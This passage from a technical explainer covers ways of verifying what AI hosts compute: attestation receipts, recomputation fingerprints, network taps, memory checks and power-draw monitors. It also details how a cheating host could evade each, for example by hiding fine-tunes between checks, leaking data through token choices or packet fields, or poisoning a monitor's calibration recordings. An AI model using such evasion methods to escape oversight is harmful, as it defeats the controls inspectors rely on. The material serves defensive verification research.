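The bigger difference is memory. Full fine-tuning typically stores each weight, its gradient (how the error depends on it) and two running averages, often at four bytes each. For 70 billion parameters that comes to 1,120 GB, which would not fit in the 752 GB of eight 94 GB GPUs without memory-saving methods. With an adapter, the host needs the 140 GB of weights plus a little more, so the machine that serves the model can also train it. Thinking Machines found that adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized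 instruction datasets, provided every layer had one. Adapters fell behind when the data exceeded what they could store.

Fine-tuning can produce a file small enough to email. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about three million parameters, or about 6 MB at two bytes each.

Real runs can be much slower than the estimate. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 instructions and answers in roughly four and a half hours on one H100. If those examples averaged 500 tokens, which is probably too high, the GPU ran at about 5% of $10^{15}$ operations a second. At that rate, the hospital's host would need about two hours instead of 20 minutes.

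Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own scored attempts, also takes more computation. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), generating each attempt, checking it against a reference copy of the model and training on it takes about ten operations per parameter per token in total. One of Thinking Machines' experiments used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each. At 500 tokens an attempt, the same programme on the hospital's model would take about 13 hours at 30% efficiency. Generation is usually less efficient than that, so a day is more realistic.

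#### Why an inspector would miss it

The half-hour run uses about four of the machine's 192 chip-hours in a day. In the earlier compute accounts, an inspector who assumed 25% utilisation had 58 chip-hours left unexplained, enough for more than a dozen such runs. If the inspector instead asked for fresh evidence at random times, once an hour on average, a half-hour diversion would fall between two requests about 61% of the time.

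Most proposals for monitoring computation target workloads far larger than this fine-tune. Baker and colleagues cover only workloads that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. The fine-tune is about 240,000 times smaller than the $10^{24}$-operation threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of chips, so that the group can serve text but can't join a large distributed training run. Their example allows fast connections among 128 chips, and the hospital's host needs only eight.

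Such rules are still useful, because preventing the most dangerous models from being trained also prevents anyone from fine-tuning them. But a rule against fine-tuning itself, for example to remove a model's refusals, can't depend on noticing the computation in a monthly account.

### When prompts become training data

Customers supply the kind of text a host would want for fine-tuning. At 10,000 tokens a second, the hospital's server handles 10 million tokens in about 17 minutes. The pharmacist may reasonably ask whether a patient's medication list will be used to train someone's next model.

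A signed response doesn't show whether the server kept a copy of the prompt. To hash the prompt, the server must have it in readable form, and it can write a copy to the host's disk before or after signing. The request hash is the same whether or not it does. A receipt's "policy version" field could name a policy of never storing prompts, but the server software writes that label.

The hospital can't settle the question afterwards either. Membership inference tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) summarises research finding that the method can't reliably confirm or refute that a record was used, particularly for large models. The hospital would also need access to the model.

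Two conditions together do keep prompts sent to the server out of the host's training data. The encryption on the connection must end inside the TEE, and the attested code must not store or export prompts or any weights trained on them. The host then handles only encrypted text. To check this, the verifier has to look at several things that receipts don't cover:

- **The connection key.** The attestation report should contain a hash of the public key that protects the connection, as it does in Tsyrulnikov's TDX construction. If a load balancer outside the CVM decrypts the traffic, the host can read the prompts before they reach any attested code.
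- **Everything the code writes or sends.** Request logs, crash reports, usage statistics and saved caches can all contain prompts. The auditor should list each file the server writes and each outside address it can contact.
- **Settings that the host controls.** An environment variable that turns on request logging must be fixed by the measured code or covered by the measurement.
- **The GPU.** The prompt travels to the GPU too. Asad and Grunseid describe a confidential mode in which the GPU releases its session keys only after its attestation checks out, but the verifier still needs the GPU's own report.
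- **Any ability to train.** Software could fine-tune an adapter on the prompts inside the TEE and export only the adapter. No prompt would leave, but the prompts would have become training data all the same. The auditor should check that the code can't train, or can't export the result.

An auditor who reads only for leaks of text could easily pass over the last item.

Even a clean audit covers only one route by which patient data could leak. The hospital's records system also holds the medication list, and an intermediary such as NanoGPT can read the prompts it forwards. The guarantee holds only while the TEE remains secure.

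### Attesting the training run

If a host wants to show how it trained a model, it can run the training inside a TEE and have the TEE sign the result. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, introduced the first framework for attesting training and data along with responses, extending the early prototype described above. It uses separate protected programs inside Intel SGX for different jobs. The training program takes a dataset $D$, a description of the model's architecture $A$ and a configuration $T$ that lists settings such as the number of passes over the data. It trains the model $M$ and signs

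$$\sigma_{\text{train}} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(M),\, H(A),\, H(D),\, H(T)\big)$$

Another program measures a property of the dataset, such as the ratio of men to women, and signs the result together with $H(D)$. A third signs test scores together with $H(M)$. Because the hashes match, a verifier can link these records to an input-output attestation and conclude, for example, that an answer came from a model with a certain accuracy, trained on data with a certain ratio of men to women.

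The hardware can hash a patient dataset, but no such measurement can show whether the patients agreed to its use. Duddu and colleagues leave facts like this to an outside organisation that signs a certificate for the dataset. The verifier also needs a list of which programs may attest which properties, since any program in a TEE can sign any statement.

Attestation added at most 0.32% to training time, but the models were tiny and trained on a CPU. The largest had 14.7 million parameters and took almost 11 hours to train, and a film-review classifier with only two million took about 59 hours.

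#### From small classifiers to language models

Chantasantitam and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Laminator, moved the idea to a TDX virtual machine with an H100 in confidential mode. They had to handle datasets too large for protected memory. If the data stays on the host's disk and the training software reads records in random order, the host can swap a record after the software has checked it, much as Li and colleagues did with weight files. Hashing each record as the software reads it prevents this, but an ordinary running hash would depend on the random order.

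Their answer is a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. The software turns each record $d_i$, joined to its position $i$, into a number and multiplies the numbers together modulo a large prime $p$:

$$h_D = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod p$$

With toy values of 3, 5 and 7 and $p = 11$, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, regardless of the order of the records. Including each record's position stops the host from supplying the record at position 7 when the software asks for the one at position 3.

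For fine-tuning, the signed record links the hashes of the original model, the tokenizer, the dataset, the settings and the finished model with the GPU's attestation. This added 0.1 to 2.3% to the time taken for three models with about four to eight billion parameters. Hashing a record took about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the task, so the relative overhead was much larger for short tasks, at around 40% for preparing a dataset. The team leaves proofs of distributed training to future work and assumes that the weights fit on one GPU. The hospital's 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB and would not fit.

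Several other proposals address different gaps:

- *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) is for machines whose GPUs have no confidential mode. A TEE on the CPU holds the model and its random numbers, sends the heavy arithmetic to the unprotected GPU, and recomputes some of the results to catch cheating. It certifies differentially private training, which adds noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one record.
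- *Training Witnesses* (2026) keeps a chain of records that the trainer can add to but not rewrite. A verifier can use it to ask whether a particular sample was or wasn't used, which is close to what the pharmacist wants to know.
- *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to avoid disclosing the weights or training data. Its certificate gives the value of a stated training objective on test sequences that the auditor picks, and the paper warns against reading it as a guarantee of safety or provenance.

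Zero-knowledge proofs don't need trusted hardware, but they take a lot of computation. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite an earlier scheme in which a single training step of VGG11, an image classifier, took about 15 minutes to verify.

### Other models from the same weights

Suppose the host fine-tunes the hospital's model on public medical textbooks inside a TEE and receives a genuine certificate. The certificate shows how the host made that model, but not whether the host fine-tuned the same starting weights on patients' prompts the following night.

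The certificate in *Training Witnesses* is meant to show that the certified model had "no undeclared updates" at any step of its training. A trainer could still copy the partly trained weights after step 1,000 and continue training them on another machine with different data. The original chain would remain complete, and it would correctly show that the pharmacist's prompt was not used to train the certified model, but it would not cover the copy.

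A key holder can restrict unrecorded fine-tuning by releasing the key to encrypted weights only to approved software that either can't train or signs a record of every training run. Anyone who wants to fine-tune off the record must then first extract the weights. This works against a host that never had a readable copy, but not against a developer that had the weights before encrypting them, and nobody can impose it on an open model like the hospital's.

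## Evidence that can cover what the signatures omit

A receipt is reliable only if the TEE that signed it is, and it covers only the response it describes. To check the receipt itself or anything it leaves out, an inspector needs evidence from equipment that the host doesn't control. A verifier can check a single response by repeating the calculation elsewhere. To find out what else the host might be doing, an inspector can record the traffic that leaves the building, test what the chips hold in memory, or measure how much electricity they draw.

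### Running the request again

In recomputation, a verifier takes the recorded request, loads the model on equipment it trusts, and checks whether the model produces the recorded response. The hospital can do this because its model is public. If the host had answered the pharmacist with a smaller model, the recomputed response would differ from the recorded one, even if the host had forged the receipt with a stolen attestation key. For a secret model, the developer or an auditor with access to the weights would have to run the check. Whoever runs the check has to read the pharmacist's prompt.

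The difficulty is that two honest computers often get slightly different results. A computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits,

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \to 1000 + 4 \to 1000, \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) \to 1000 + 8 \to 1010$$

A GPU adds up thousands of products in parallel. Its circuits fix the order within small blocks, and the software library chooses how to combine the blocks. That choice depends on the shape of the matrices, which depends on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). The pharmacist's question can therefore give slightly different numbers at noon, when the server is busier, than at midnight.

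*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured how much the outputs of embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, vary between runs. Repeated runs in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, were identical. Changing the batch size shifted the numbers by up to about $10^{-7}$ at 32-bit precision, and by up to $10^{-4}$ at 16-bit precision on a GPU. In a chat model, a shift that small can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs.

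To avoid this, the verifier can feed the recorded answer into the model instead of generating a new one, and compare the numbers inside the model at each step. The verifier has to either tolerate small rounding differences or eliminate them.

### A fingerprint that tolerates rounding

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) takes the tolerant approach. As the host generates an answer, it records a fingerprint of the activations in the model's last layer, from which the model computes its word scores. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of these activations per token. Once every 32 tokens, TOPLOC keeps the 128 largest, because rounding distorts small values most. It then fits a polynomial through their positions and values and stores the coefficients, which take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the full activations. The fingerprint of a 500-token answer would be about 4 KB.

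The verifier runs the recorded text through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest activations, and compares them with the values the polynomial gives. A floating-point number consists of an exponent, which sets its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

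In the team's tests, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, even when the host and the verifier used different GPUs or different software for the attention layers. A different model produced at least 125. A hidden system prompt produced at least 67, even when it only told the model to praise tacos. The method made no errors in these tests, but the team chose its thresholds after looking at the error statistics, so the gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence than the lack of errors. Recording the fingerprint added 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, and validation took 81 milliseconds.

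Ong and colleagues list several changes that their method could miss. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was small, so the method may separate them reliably only if both sides use the same kind of GPU and attention software. Small edits to a prompt and light fine-tuning are also harder to detect.

The most serious gap is that the fingerprint doesn't show which model chose the words. A host could write the answer with a small model, run the finished text through the large model once, and submit a genuine fingerprint. That single pass costs the host much less than generating the answer with the large model. To catch this, the verifier must also check the word choices, for example with the fixed-seed comparison described under "Copying the weights". A small model would often choose words that the large model's scores and the recorded seed rule out.

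### Matching every bit

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that a verifier may not need any tolerance for numerical variation. Cankaya ran unmodified inference software on several NVIDIA GPUs and got bit-identical results as long as certain conditions stayed the same. Different physical cards of the same GPU model also agreed. Ong and colleagues attribute part of the variation to unpredictable scheduling on the GPU, but Cankaya's experiments suggest that the variation comes mostly from unrecorded conditions.

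A verifier needs five pieces of information to repeat a calculation exactly. A receipt in Tsyrulnikov's format contains few of them:

| What the verifier has to know | What the receipt contains |
|---|---|
| The GPU model | Nothing |
| The exact weights, in the form the server used | A hash of the stored files, which the server may have compressed afterwards |
| How the server split the model across GPUs | Nothing |
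| The versions of all relevant software | Measurements, if they cover everything |
| The batch size at every step | Nothing |

Only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one integer per step. A server that reads new prompts and generates answers in the same step must also record the length of each. The verifier needs the seed and the sampling settings to reproduce the words as well as the activations.

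The method fails for one kind of operation, atomic addition, in which the GPU adds partial results in whatever order they finish. That order differs from run to run. Cankaya found atomic additions only in some of the software components that handle integer-compressed models. The same compressed Qwen model gave repeatable results with one of these components and varying results with another, so a host that wants to be checkable can choose a component that gives repeatable results.

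The verifier doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPUs. It matched all 71 million intermediate values for one attention block of a small Qwen model on a 4,000-token input. Instead of storing all the intermediate values, the host can store just a hash of the activations at the end of a long text, since almost any earlier difference would change the hash.

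Emulation is slow, so an inspector would check only a random sample. If a fraction $p$ of the host's records are false, the chance that a sample of $k$ records includes at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

An inspector who samples 3,200 records has a 96% chance of catching a host that falsifies 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. Cankaya estimates that about three server processors could recompute a sample of that size every day, and that a much larger sample of long texts would need about 275. Emulating the rounding would probably require at least ten times as many processors in both cases.

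Exact matching can reveal some hidden work. If the host adds an unreported request to a batch, the larger batch size may change the rounding, and the fingerprint would then fail to match the declared batch. A job that runs between batches or on another GPU would not affect the fingerprint. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting prompt processing, and the contents of the other requests never had any effect. DeepSeek-V4's software is designed to give the same result at every batch size, which makes recomputation easier but removes this way of detecting hidden requests.

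Cankaya's experiments cover only inference on NVIDIA hardware, and training software uses atomic additions more often. The emulator doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, although repeated runs of several such models on real GPUs matched.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let the verifier check an answer without seeing the weights, but they require a lot of computation. Ong and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 scheme, took 986 seconds to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to validate it. They calculate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prove. The validation time looks doubtful, because checking is usually much faster than proving in such schemes, and all these figures are old for a fast-moving field. In an undated working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs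 as a fallback until they mature.

### Recording everything that leaves the building

Recomputation can expose a false record but not work that the host never recorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps to detect such work. A tap would sit on every cable between a data centre's computers and the outside world, hash all the data that passes in either direction, and send only the hashes to the inspector. The host would have to store the data. Later, the inspector would pick hashes at random, and the host would have to send the matching data to a secure facility that replays the requests. The inspector would learn whether the replay matched but would not see the data.

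The taps are meant to make hidden work useless by ensuring that its results can't leave without a record the host has to explain. They don't prevent the work itself, but if a host trained a forbidden model and sent the weights out, the traffic would contain 140 GB that no declared request accounts for.

A host could still try to hide data in harmless-looking traffic, such as in the padding of network packets or the gaps between them. The proposed device overwrites the unused fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some of those fields must be random for security, and whoever picks the values could hide messages in them, so the host and the inspector each contribute a random number and combine the two.

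Text is harder to clean. Cankaya and colleagues assume that replay leaves about 0.1 bits of hidden capacity per token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that gives

$$2 \times 10^5 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 4 \times 10^7\ \text{bits per second}$$

which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the host controls every answer at full load. Exact recomputation could push the figure towards zero. Fake hardware failures, by contrast, would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. But a small leak can still matter if the hidden job's result is short, such as the answer to a military planning question.

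The scheme works only if data has no other way out, such as radio signals or undeclared cables, so inspectors have to monitor the building. The host also has to store a great deal of data. For 100,000 GPUs sending one token per message, Cankaya and colleagues calculate about 1,260 petabytes a year, which would need roughly €22.5 million worth of disks. They put this at under 1% of the data centre's cost, and better packaging would reduce it greatly. Nobody has yet built the full device, although similar components are in commercial use.

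The paper's appendix suggests that enough successful replays would show that the host had no spare capacity for hidden work. That follows only if the declared work nearly fills the machines. In the hospital example, the signed responses accounted for 17.5% of nominal capacity, so even if every replay succeeded, the other 82.5% would be unexplained.

In a confidential service, encrypted connections end inside the TEE, so a tap outside it records only encrypted text. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the host store the encryption keys for later checks, but the host of a confidential service never has those keys. The attested software would have to save them and release them only to the verification facility. An auditor would need to examine that code closely, because a mistake could expose every patient's prompt.

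### Memory and the links between chips

Hidden work needs memory as well as time. An inspector could fill the memory that the declared model doesn't need with random data, then ask at unpredictable moments for a hash of part of it, with a short deadline. Nobody can compress random data, so a host that had overwritten it to make room for another model would have to fetch a saved copy before it could answer.

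The hospital's eight GPUs have 752 GB of memory, and the declared model takes up 140 GB. Suppose its conversations need another 200 GB and random data fills the remaining 412 GB. A second 70-billion-parameter model would displace 140 GB of the random data. Reading that data back from a disk at 10 GB a second would take 14 seconds, so a deadline of a few seconds would expose the host.

This kind of timed check limits how much undeclared data the chips can hold at that moment, assuming the host has no faster place to keep the copy, such as the server's main memory or an unlisted GPU. The host could also hide a small model in the space set aside for conversations. The check doesn't detect a host using the declared model for a forbidden purpose, because the weights are already loaded. Cankaya's working paper treats such misuse as the hardest violation to detect, and lists "memory pinging" only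 as an optional addition to network taps. Other researchers have proposed new hardware, a small chip added to the GPU's memory to monitor its traffic.

An inspector can also limit the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart's example, described earlier, allows fast connections among 128 chips and only slow ones beyond. Sixteen machines like the hospital's would make up such a group and produce 160,000 tokens a second. Even at 200 bytes per token, which is a wasteful format, their answers need only 32 MB a second. Several groups that train one 70-billion-parameter model together have to exchange updates to its weights. One full exchange at two bytes per parameter would take

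$$\frac{140\ \text{GB}}{32\ \text{MB per second}} \approx 4{,}400\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 73 minutes. Ten thousand exchanges would take well over a year. The limit caps how closely groups can cooperate, provided that the inspector controls the equipment that enforces it and that no other cables connect them. Developers can weaken it by compressing updates or exchanging them less often.

### What a power meter can rule out

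Every calculation uses energy, so readings from a meter on the power supply might put an upper limit on how much a host could have computed. The meter can sit outside the machine, where the host's software can't alter the readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how tight that limit is when the host tries to cheat.

On an NVIDIA A100, the team measured the energy per operation as 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit multiplication of zeros and 19.5 for 32-bit multiplication of awkward numbers. They assume that the inspector can confirm which number format the declared work used. Even with the format known, the energy for 16-bit work ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, mainly because of the values in the matrices.

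A cheating host can run its declared work at the cheap end of this range, let the inspector assume the expensive end, and spend the difference on hidden work. The cheapest hidden operations cost about 0.51 picojoules each. Let $h$ be the share of the GPU's capacity that the declared work uses. As a multiple of that capacity, the hidden work that the energy reading can't rule out is

$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h \cdot \frac{2.19 - 1.10}{0.51} + 0.26$$

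The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the GPU draws when idle. The hidden work also has to fit into the remaining time, which limits it to $2(1-h)$, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The smaller of the two limits applies, and it peaks at about 1.16 when $h$ is 0.42, where the two are equal. A GPU that is officially 42% busy could therefore be running more hidden operations than it could perform at full speed in the declared format. At the hospital's 17.5%, the limit would be 0.63 if its GPUs behaved like the A100.

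The 1.16 figure is an upper limit because it assumes the cheater has every advantage at once. To see how much a real attack could hide, Kimpson and colleagues built pairs of runs that drew the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The best cheating run hid 0.41 of the GPU's capacity. The true worst case for that GPU therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, a range too wide to be much use by itself.

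Extra information tightens the limit, and each row below adds to the one above:

| What the inspector also knows or assumes | Hidden work that the meter can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, measured by running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two transformer workloads that the team measured | 0.071 |
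| The GPU stayed in active use and never went cold | 0.059 |

The drop to 0.34 depends on knowing the GPU's clock speed, and the team reports that no current method lets an inspector observe it reliably. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 1. The step to 0.071 assumes that the cheat wants to do useful work. This excludes useless operations that take few resources, such as multiplying zeros, but the team doesn't claim that all useful work takes as many resources as its two examples.

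Even the best figure is too loose for a large host. To rule out $10^{24}$ hidden operations in a year at the 10,000-GPU data centre discussed earlier, an inspector could leave at most 0.32% of capacity unexplained. If 5.9% could go unseen on every GPU, the host would reach that total in about 20 days. The team has not worked out a limit for many GPUs together, where the host can choose how to spread the work among them. The measurements also came from the GPU's own energy counter, and an external meter would add uncertainty because it also measures the energy used by cooling and power conversion.

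### Recognising work that nobody declared

A power reading can also be compared with recordings of permitted work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes 23.4 hours of recordings from a current probe clamped onto a supply cable of one NVIDIA H200. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and idling. The hidden work was training, disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or slowing it down.

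Kimpson's monitor is trained only on declared work, so the inspector doesn't have to anticipate every way of disguising hidden training. The monitor cuts the recording into five-second windows and scores how unusual each one is. A separate recording of declared work sets the threshold, and an alarm is raised when three of five consecutive windows score above it.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, though 47 of those episodes began while an alarm was already on. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idle. Only about half an hour involved generating answers, so the true false-alarm rate during serving could be as high as six an hour.

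An alarm means only that the GPU did something unlike the declared work. When the GPU ran undeclared calculations that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and their scores overlapped with those of training. The monitor also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so produced no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions rather than directly to an accusation.

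The monitor depends on clean recordings, but the host controls the machine while the inspector makes them. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, about a minute and a half, to the 340 windows that set the threshold. The monitor then missed every window of one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms on declared work. An honest mistake also caused failures. The monitor missed all 188 episodes when it had learned only answer generation but idle periods helped set the threshold. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recordings and later test the monitor with training that resembles what a cheat would hide.

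A half-hour fine-tune on the hospital's host could easily fall between random requests for evidence, but such a continuous current monitor would have the whole half hour to detect it. However, Kimpson tested one GPU and a model of 168 million parameters, and none of the disguises adapted to the monitor. A commercial host that runs many models would need recordings of all of them. The study also didn't test hidden inference with an undeclared model, which may look much like declared inference.

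### Receipts as the declarations to check

All these methods compare a measurement with a statement of what the host did. Receipts can supply much of that statement, and the inspector doesn't have to trust them for this purpose. Each receipt commits the host to a specific request, response and model before the inspector chooses what to check, so recomputation can detect a false one.

The host should hand over its receipts, or publish a hash that covers all of them, before the inspector selects a sample. Otherwise, it could prepare good records for the selected requests. The inspector also can't sample a receipt that the host withheld. Network taps help because a response that left the building without a receipt still produced traffic that the host has to explain.

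| Method | What receipts contribute | What the host still has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | A commitment to the request, the response and the model files | The texts, the seed and settings, the GPU model and the batch sizes |
| Network taps | A record that links a stretch of traffic to a declared request | The exact data sent, and the keys if it was encrypted |
| Timed memory checks | The identity, and so the size, of the model that should be in memory | The memory used for conversations |
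| Power measurement | A list of the requests that used energy | Token counts, the number format and the clock speed |
| Supply-current monitoring | The times when the server was answering | Supervised recordings of each kind of declared work |

Suppose the current probe shows a GPU generating text at 3 a.m. and the host has no receipts for that hour. The monitor alone would classify this as declared work, because generating text is permitted. Comparing the recording with the receipts shows that somebody was using a model and the host did not report who. The inspector would need a trusted clock for this comparison, since the time in a receipt comes from the server.

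The power study by Kimpson and colleagues shows most clearly why the declaration has to be checked. It assumes that the declared work ran, and a meter can't confirm that. If a host signs receipts for a million answers it never computed, it can use the energy those answers would have needed for hidden work, and the meter reading will still match the declaration. Recomputation alone may not expose this, because a host could compute a few plausible records in advance. The fraud would be harder if customers confirmed that they received the answers.

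### Whether to trust the chips at all

Researchers disagree about whether a verification system for rival governments should rely on secure hardware. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue that it should. They propose adding a processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering, to monitor the chip's work and check it against agreed rules. Because the checks run automatically on the device, a developer wouldn't have to show its models or data to an auditor. The processor could also block forbidden work before it starts, whereas network taps can only reveal a violation afterwards.

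The quickest option Petrie and Aarne describe is software in the TEEs of the CPUs that manage AI chips, which is close to how receipts work today. They acknowledge that this relies on the limited security of existing devices. New components built into the chips would be safer but slow to arrive. They estimate that such chips would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. Parts that fit existing machines, such as a modified network card, could shorten the wait.

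Cankaya's working paper argues for avoiding trusted chips. Companies probably can't secure their products against hostile governments or their own. Nobody has a reliable way to show that an advanced chip contains no hidden sabotage, and a treaty might be needed too soon to wait years for new hardware. The paper therefore treats any chip that a party didn't make domestically as untrusted, even after an inspection. Each side would build its own simple devices, which would duplicate and compare each other's calculations. Both sides would have to trust only the parts that inspectors can examine directly, such as the glass splitters that copy a light signal.

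To address the fear of sabotage, Petrie and Aarne want public designs that outsiders can audit. They prefer to place the added processor on the chip's data connections, so that nobody has to trust the chip's internal workings. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could let both sides trust a component, but they treat this only as an extra layer of defence. They cite a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing that found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and that sabotage in a finished chip can't be patched.

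The tap-based approach requires inspectors to guard the site, check the wiring and control who touches the equipment, while the host stores enormous amounts of confidential data for possible replay. Petrie and Aarne's enclosures are meant to reduce the need for inspectors on site, but Cankaya argues that physical monitoring will be necessary for the foreseeable future whatever hardware the parties use. The attacks on attestation keys described earlier support Cankaya's view, because a host with access to its own machines could carry them out.

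Much of the dispute depends on who distrusts whom. Settling a hospital's bill wouldn't justify installing network taps. Cankaya's argument is stronger for a treaty between rivals, but the taps exist only as a design, while TEEs are on sale. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which would be a cheap way to find out whether the approach works in practice.
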